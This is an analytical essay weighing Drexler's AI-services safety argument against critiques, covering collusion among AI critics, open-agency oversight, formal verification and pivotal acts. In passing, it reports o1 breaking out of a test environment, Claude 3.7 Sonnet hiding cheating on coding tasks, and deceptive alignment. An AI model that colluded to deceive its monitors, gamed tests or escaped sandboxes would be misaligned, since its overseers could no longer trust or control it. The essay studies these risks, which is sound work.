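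Language models weaken Drexler's safety argument more than his definitions. He had argued against AGI agents partly because he thought packing every ability into one system would be needlessly difficult. In his 2023 review, he conceded that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", and that general agents may be easier to develop than he had thought. A language model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play the part of a dangerous agent. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer, but he considered their development likely.

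Drexler also predicted that the services people deal with directly would "evolve toward acting as functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". This outward behavior is close to the convergence that Ngo expected. Drexler's remaining claim is that the separate components inside these services, each with bounded goals, would be easier for people to monitor and upgrade.

### What training for results produces

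Drexler restated the case more recently in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together two years of essays and treats intelligence as a resource that people can apply through organised workflows. Drexler observes that systems with several components have become dominant, and that the workflows developers call "agentic" mostly organise work on tasks. Training rewards a model for performing tasks, and the model's own survival is not part of the objective. Models can pursue goals and reason about them, but Drexler sees this as a learned skill that a given context brings out. A long-term goal need not organise everything else they do.

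*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that developers grow AI systems by training and can't simply decide that they will turn out docile, and that as training makes systems more effective, they become more driven and behave more like agents. It adds that longer tasks require more initiative, and that laboratories want agents because customers and investors do. Its examples include o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating.

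These examples show initiative in completing a task, but not a goal that outlasts it. So far, the same is true of more recent cases of agents cheating on bounded tasks. But the cheating does weaken Drexler's argument from the training objective. Nobody at Anthropic asked Claude to hide its shortcuts, yet training produced a model that did. So the fact that the objective doesn't include self-preservation is only modest evidence that training won't produce it. Drexler accepts that deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' aims, is a real risk. He regards it as an engineering and governance problem that greater capability doesn't make inevitable.

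The commercial half of the supplement's argument has held up best. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a long-standing admirer, lists topics missing from Drexler's work. These include when people would want agents even with plenty of capable non-agentic AI available, and the trend towards models so large that only a few companies can compete.

### Teams made of copies

By late 2026, Anthropic was running agents in large teams, and both sides could find support in the results. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents had worked on it for 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that splits each statement into smaller ones and shows which are ready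 to work on. A researcher also gave the agents direction. This looks a lot like Drexler's pool, because the tasks were bounded and people designed the structure.

Two months later, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a second attempt, without the platform and without a researcher steering. The team consisted of a lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of the same model. They received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and some general-purpose tools, including a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. The prompt instructed the lead to divide up the work but didn't specify how. The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces) as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

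| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Human steering during the run | Yes | No |
| Way of dividing the work | Purpose-built platform | Chosen by the agents |

The comparison favors the second team, which had a newer model, 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, and a list of milestones. Still, it supports Ngo's prediction that structures designed by people would become less necessary. Drexler's approach remained mostly in the limits on the team's work. The assignment had a clear end, each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

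It is debatable whether a thousand copies of one model count as many systems. A critic of Barnett's argued in 2023 that copies of GPT-4 share the same memories and largely the same values, so they would have little reason to form rival factions. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service that didn't plot with its other copies to achieve long-term goals. The Fermat team weakens that reply a little, because its members coordinated for more than a day, though on a goal that people had set.

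Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when each can call another like a tool, with a well-defined request and response, but struggle as long-lived peers with goals of their own and no clear hierarchy. This favours Drexler's service-based design for now, though Anthropic thinks agents need to get better at working as peers. By Anthropic's own account, business use still involves "teams of humans setting the strategy, and Claude executing the work" (*Building effective human-agent teams*), the division of labour that Drexler predicted for leaders.

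Researchers who study such groups have recently taken up Drexler's idea, but they are more worried about where it leads. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) cites his 2019 report in arguing that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. Such agents could also form group agents, as people do when they set up corporations. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that if the general ability arises from the agents' interactions, developers who test each agent in isolation could miss it.

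Good teamwork may make a pool of services more like an agent. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Riedl and colleagues, who found signs that groups of language models can provide information about a target that no member provides alone. The groups performed well when they acted as integrated units, with shared objectives and complementary contributions. Drexler argued that a pool needn't behave like a single agent because its members have different goals, as in the vote over the footbridge, but customers paying for a finished bridge would prefer a team that agrees.

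## Can AI services handle large tasks, including defence against dangerous agents?

In 2023 Drexler proposed organising AI systems into what he calls an open agency, so that they can take on very large tasks and still check one another. Agreement helps systems work together, but it is dangerous if they also have to catch one another's mistakes. Drexler contrasts an open agency with an opaque, unitary agent that does all the planning and acting itself. An open agency suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which combines many skills over months or years. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game.

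### How an open agency works

Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine factory. An open agency would handle the project roughly like this:

1. Officials describe the goal, the budget and the constraints. Generative models, which produce varied outputs on request as language models do, write many different plans.
2. Other AI systems criticise the plans, and the agency discards most of them.
3. The officials compare the plans that are left, ask for changes and choose one.
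4. Further systems carry out parts of the plan, each with its own task, schedule and budget.
5. Those systems report back, auditors check the reports, and the officials revise the plan or stop the project.

Much of this was already in the 2019 report, where engineers chose among designs for a bridge. Drexler's new argument draws on language models. A model that writes plans on request takes the goal as a prompt, so it has no obvious reason to resist when someone changes the goal. Drexler also says that he is describing roles, and that one large, very capable model could in principle fill all of them. In his words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". This updates Drexler's account to include foundation models, but gives up the protection that narrow systems would have offered.

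One critic thought Drexler had made the comparison too easy, since a unitary agent can also have a budget and write down its plans. Organisations with many parts can also persist in pursuing their goals, as corporations and totalitarian states show. Both points seem to merit an answer, which has to be based on how well the checks work.

Choosing among plans is a weak check by itself. Another commenter pointed out that picking one plan out of $N$ conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about what people want. Choosing among eight plans conveys at most three bits. If officials could read four billion plans, their choice would convey about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a single plan might be many kilobytes long. The commenter suggested having people compare plans two at a time, with the planner learning from each answer, which would convey up to one bit per comparison. Even then, nearly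 everything in the plan would come from the planner, and the officials would depend on the critics to find its flaws.

### When critics might keep quiet

This arrangement fails if the critics collude with the planner to deceive the officials, and adding more critics would not help. In 2019, Drexler listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and he added one about communication in a 2022 restatement.

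| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot survives if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Free communication (added in 2022) | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved |
| Everyone knows the situation | Systems lack shared knowledge of it |

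Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Several competing planners give better answers than one, and varied critics catch more errors. A frozen model that starts each problem afresh gives stable results and cannot build on past dealings. Drexler therefore thinks a group of systems can be more trustworthy than any of its members.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied to the 2022 version with an example of twenty systems, all much smarter than the people in charge. He sees "a certain hubris" in expecting to stop the systems from cooperating if they would all benefit. They wouldn't need to share goals, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to do the same. People can't make such predictions, so they would be left out.

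A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows where the two sides part. Suppose a plot among twenty systems fails if any of them reports it. Reporting earns a system 1, a successful plot earns it $V$, and a failed plot earns nothing. If each of the other nineteen keeps quiet with an independent probability $s$, joining pays only when

$$s^{19}\,V > 1$$

With $s = 0.5$, $V$ has to be above about 524,000. A service that cares only about its present task has far less than that to gain, but a system that wants to control the future might gain that much. Yudkowsky would also dispute that the systems are independent. If they can predict one another well enough to make a single joint decision, the plot succeeds with probability 0.5, and $V$ only has to be above 2.

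Drexler's post had already considered a worst case of this kind. He argued in a footnote that systems clever enough to infer one another's existence would also infer that some of the others, including judges and competitors, were unlike them, and that a plot was therefore risky. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he asked for explicit assumptions and said that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way. He allowed that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he thought it safer to build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem than a group trained to detect deception, since the group would have to understand deception very well.

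Drexler claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails to prevent it doesn't refute him. The researcher Adam Jermyn found this standard unhelpful, because people choosing a safety strategy need to know how likely it is to work. His objection seems fair, and so far the argument includes no probabilities.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, takes a position in between. He is convinced that developers can make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and large groups of systems. He sides with Yudkowsky on unconstrained two-player games, such as AI safety via debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a human judge. He expects the chance of collusion there to approach certainty as the systems become more superhuman.

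### Many copies, one opinion

Copies of one model are the cheapest way to fill the roles, but they are also the hardest case for Drexler. Jermyn thought copies were quite likely to collude and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler grants in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that copies "collude" in the trivial sense of giving identical answers to identical questions, and says that for some purposes people should count them as a single source. Limits on communication would still help, but many roles require systems that really differ.

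Critics with shared blind spots can miss the same flaws even if they don't collude. If each critic has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw, ten critics with independent judgement would all miss it with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, while ten copies that judge alike would miss it 80% of the time. Real critics fall between these extremes, and models from different companies may be closer to copies than they look, because their training data includes much of the same text. Giving each copy a different role in its prompt may change what it looks for, but the copies still have the same training.

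Apart from its size, the Claude team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem belongs mostly in the left-hand column of the table. This mattered little for the result, because a proof checker is a simple program that can't collude.

### Checking plans by proof

Dalrymple wanted something similar for plans that affect the physical world. His draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), has a name close to Drexler's but puts much more weight on mathematics. AI services would help people write a formal model of the relevant part of the world, and then help them express in the model's terms what must not happen. Another system would search for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A verifier would let the policy through only if it met a condition such as

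$$P_m(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\delta$ is a small probability, and $M$ is a range of models, because nobody knows which one is true. Clever AI could speed up the check without being able to change its result. Human representatives would still bargain over the goals and decide whether to deploy the policy, which would run for a limited period, perhaps some decades.

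Drexler's agency relies on varied critics and human judgement, whereas Dalrymple's relies on $M$ containing a model close to reality. A proof offers no protection from a danger that every model in $M$ leaves out. Dalrymple expected any failure of his main hypotheses to show up before deployment, so that the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is reasonable if the failure is that nobody can find a proof, but a danger missing from the models is harder to notice.

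In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note that Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research funder ARIA, had largely replaced the draft. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the wider family of such plans, which combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. ARIA later widened the programme to include probability estimates that are guaranteed correct only in the limit, provided they come with adversarial training, which makes the work more practical but weakens the assurance. The Fermat proofs suggest that finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle, but a safety requirement such as "this factory will harm nobody" lacks the exact statement that Fermat's theorem has.

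### Soares's dilemma

In a July 2022 post about why various safety plans miss the hardest part of the alignment problem, Soares argued that if AI is split into services, either the services lack what is central to intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to contain "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)". He thinks the hard part is that a system's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Soares presented the argument as an imagined conversation with Drexler and warned that his version of Drexler might not match the real one.

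Drexler replied that his argument about collusion makes "no assumption that intelligence must be limited". He in effect accepts the second half of the dilemma. A service may have any level of intelligence and be imperfectly aligned, provided other systems can catch what it does wrong. Dalrymple likewise expected the planner to contain the general intelligence, which formal specifications would direct. He didn't mind being accused of bypassing the central problem, if that problem is to build a system that humanity could happily defer to forever.

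The first half of the dilemma, that services would be too weak to matter, now looks wrong. General models working on bounded tasks do difficult research, so services are plainly strong enough. The second half describes the usual situation in 2026, when the service is often a general model with a narrow assignment. Drexler's reply therefore depends on the checks around that model. If the model's abilities suddenly outgrew those of the critics checking it, as Soares fears, the critics would have to improve just as fast and remain honest.

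### The argument for a pivotal act

Even a perfectly safe pool of services wouldn't stop someone else from building a dangerous agent. For years MIRI's answer was a pivotal act, an action that decisively prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the case for one, which comes down to three premises:

1. Unless something stops them, someone will soon build an AI that kills everyone. A careful developer can't prevent this by holding back, because computing hardware and research spread.
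2. Only a very powerful AI could stop everyone else in time. Yudkowsky's stand-in for the scale of the task is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI.
3. Any AI that powerful is itself dangerous. No act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

It follows that someone has to align a very powerful system before the others arrive, and that weaker, safer services can't do the job. Yudkowsky would accept a system that carried out the act with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

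MIRI has since turned to politics. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. A halt would make the first premise false without needing a powerful AI, but governments would have to agree to it and enforce it.

Drexler accepts much of the first premise and has said himself that services make AGI agents easier to build. He disputes the second. Yudkowsky asked what weak systems could do to save the world from stronger ones that appear six months later. Drexler answered that systems limited in time and resources can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build defences first. He described this as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor", in contrast to Yudkowsky's talk of flipping it.

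### A prepared world

Bostrom listed "superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if it far exceeds the rest of civilisation in that area, so at most one agent can have it at a time. In his 2019 report, Drexler contrasts these with supercapabilities, which need only be enormous by today's standards. An agent that would overpower our world might be one capable system among many in a world that already had superintelligent services.

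Preparation would begin with simulated exercises in which one group of AI systems designs attacks and another designs defences. The exercises would favour the attackers in the kinds of weapon they could use, but give the defenders far greater resources. People would then install the defences that held up by a wide margin, before any dangerous agent existed. Security services would use surveillance to estimate the most that an untrusted group could physically do, and would step in when the estimate rose too high. They would be policing physical threats, so they wouldn't need a complete theory of human values.

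Spreading the work over many bounded tasks weakens the second premise. Whether it also avoids the third premise depends on the open agency, because a system that plans the world's defence would have to know a great deal about how to attack it.

### Who gets there first

Drexler's plan needs time between the arrival of useful services and the arrival of dangerous agents. Soares expected unified systems to "end the world" before people with separate services could save it. Another critic guessed that finding suitable services first would take a hundred times the resources now going into general systems. Language models have eased that worry, because the same general model can do the defensive work.

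How long defenders stay ahead depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has a dangerous ability, so defenders lose their lead when these models catch up with the best closed ones, if not sooner.

If $g$ is the time a laboratory keeps a model to itself before release, and $\ell$ is the time open-weight models then take to match it, defenders have roughly

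$$L = g + \ell$$

to use a new ability before everyone has it. Yudkowsky's question to Drexler supposed a gap of six months, which could mean, for example, three months of private use and three of catching up. *AGI Ruin* guessed that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the first one could. Neither figure is a measurement, so careful defenders would plan for the shorter one.

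Six months might be enough to find and fix many software flaws, but it is far too short to build a worldwide system of physical surveillance and security unless AI also speeds up construction and lawmaking. Defenders would do better to start with the abilities they already have and keep using each new model before it spreads. A short lag can also matter more when progress is fast, since models three months apart may then be very different.

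### Whether defence can win

A head start helps only if defenders have enough resources to protect themselves. Drexler expects them to have far more than attackers. He also notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security, but these proofs cover only particular properties of particular software. If OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face, even companies that work with AI every day are far from the prepared state Drexler describes.

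The exercises have a limit too, because they can test only the attacks that people or AI services come up with. Drexler says a thorough search would need a good approximation to "technological completion", meaning designs for nearly everything that is physically possible to build. Services would have to achieve this before the danger arrives, which is an enormous demand. Defence could still succeed without a thorough search if attackers need large facilities that surveillance can find. It would be much harder against an attack that needs only a small laboratory or a stolen computer account.

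### Who would run the defence

Drexler's 2019 sketch sets aside most of the politics. He wants impartial security services that protect people regardless of what hostile actors want, but a service able to stop any dangerous project could also help its owner dominate everyone else. Rival states might therefore treat building it as an attack. Drexler raises this objection to plans to put one aligned AGI in charge of the world, which he says would provoke pre-emptive opposition. A prepared world run by one country or company would face the same problem.

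Drexler writes more about politics in his later essays. In *AI Prospects*, he argued in May 2025 that uncertainty about AI's military uses favours "cooperative stability" over trying to win an arms race, and that strategic pressure could push rivals into agreements that benefit both sides. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, reports that Drexler now stresses the institutions people need to direct an ecology of AI systems.

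Soares agrees that good enough global coordination would solve the problem, but in 2022 he saw no sign of it. He suggested that anyone more hopeful should first try to get the world to prepare for the next pandemic. MIRI's halt and Drexler's prepared world would both require rival governments to let one another closely inspect their most valuable technology. A halt would need that agreement at the outset. Drexler's plan has the advantage that it could begin with one country securing its own software and laboratories, though those measures would do little to stop a dangerous agent built elsewhere.
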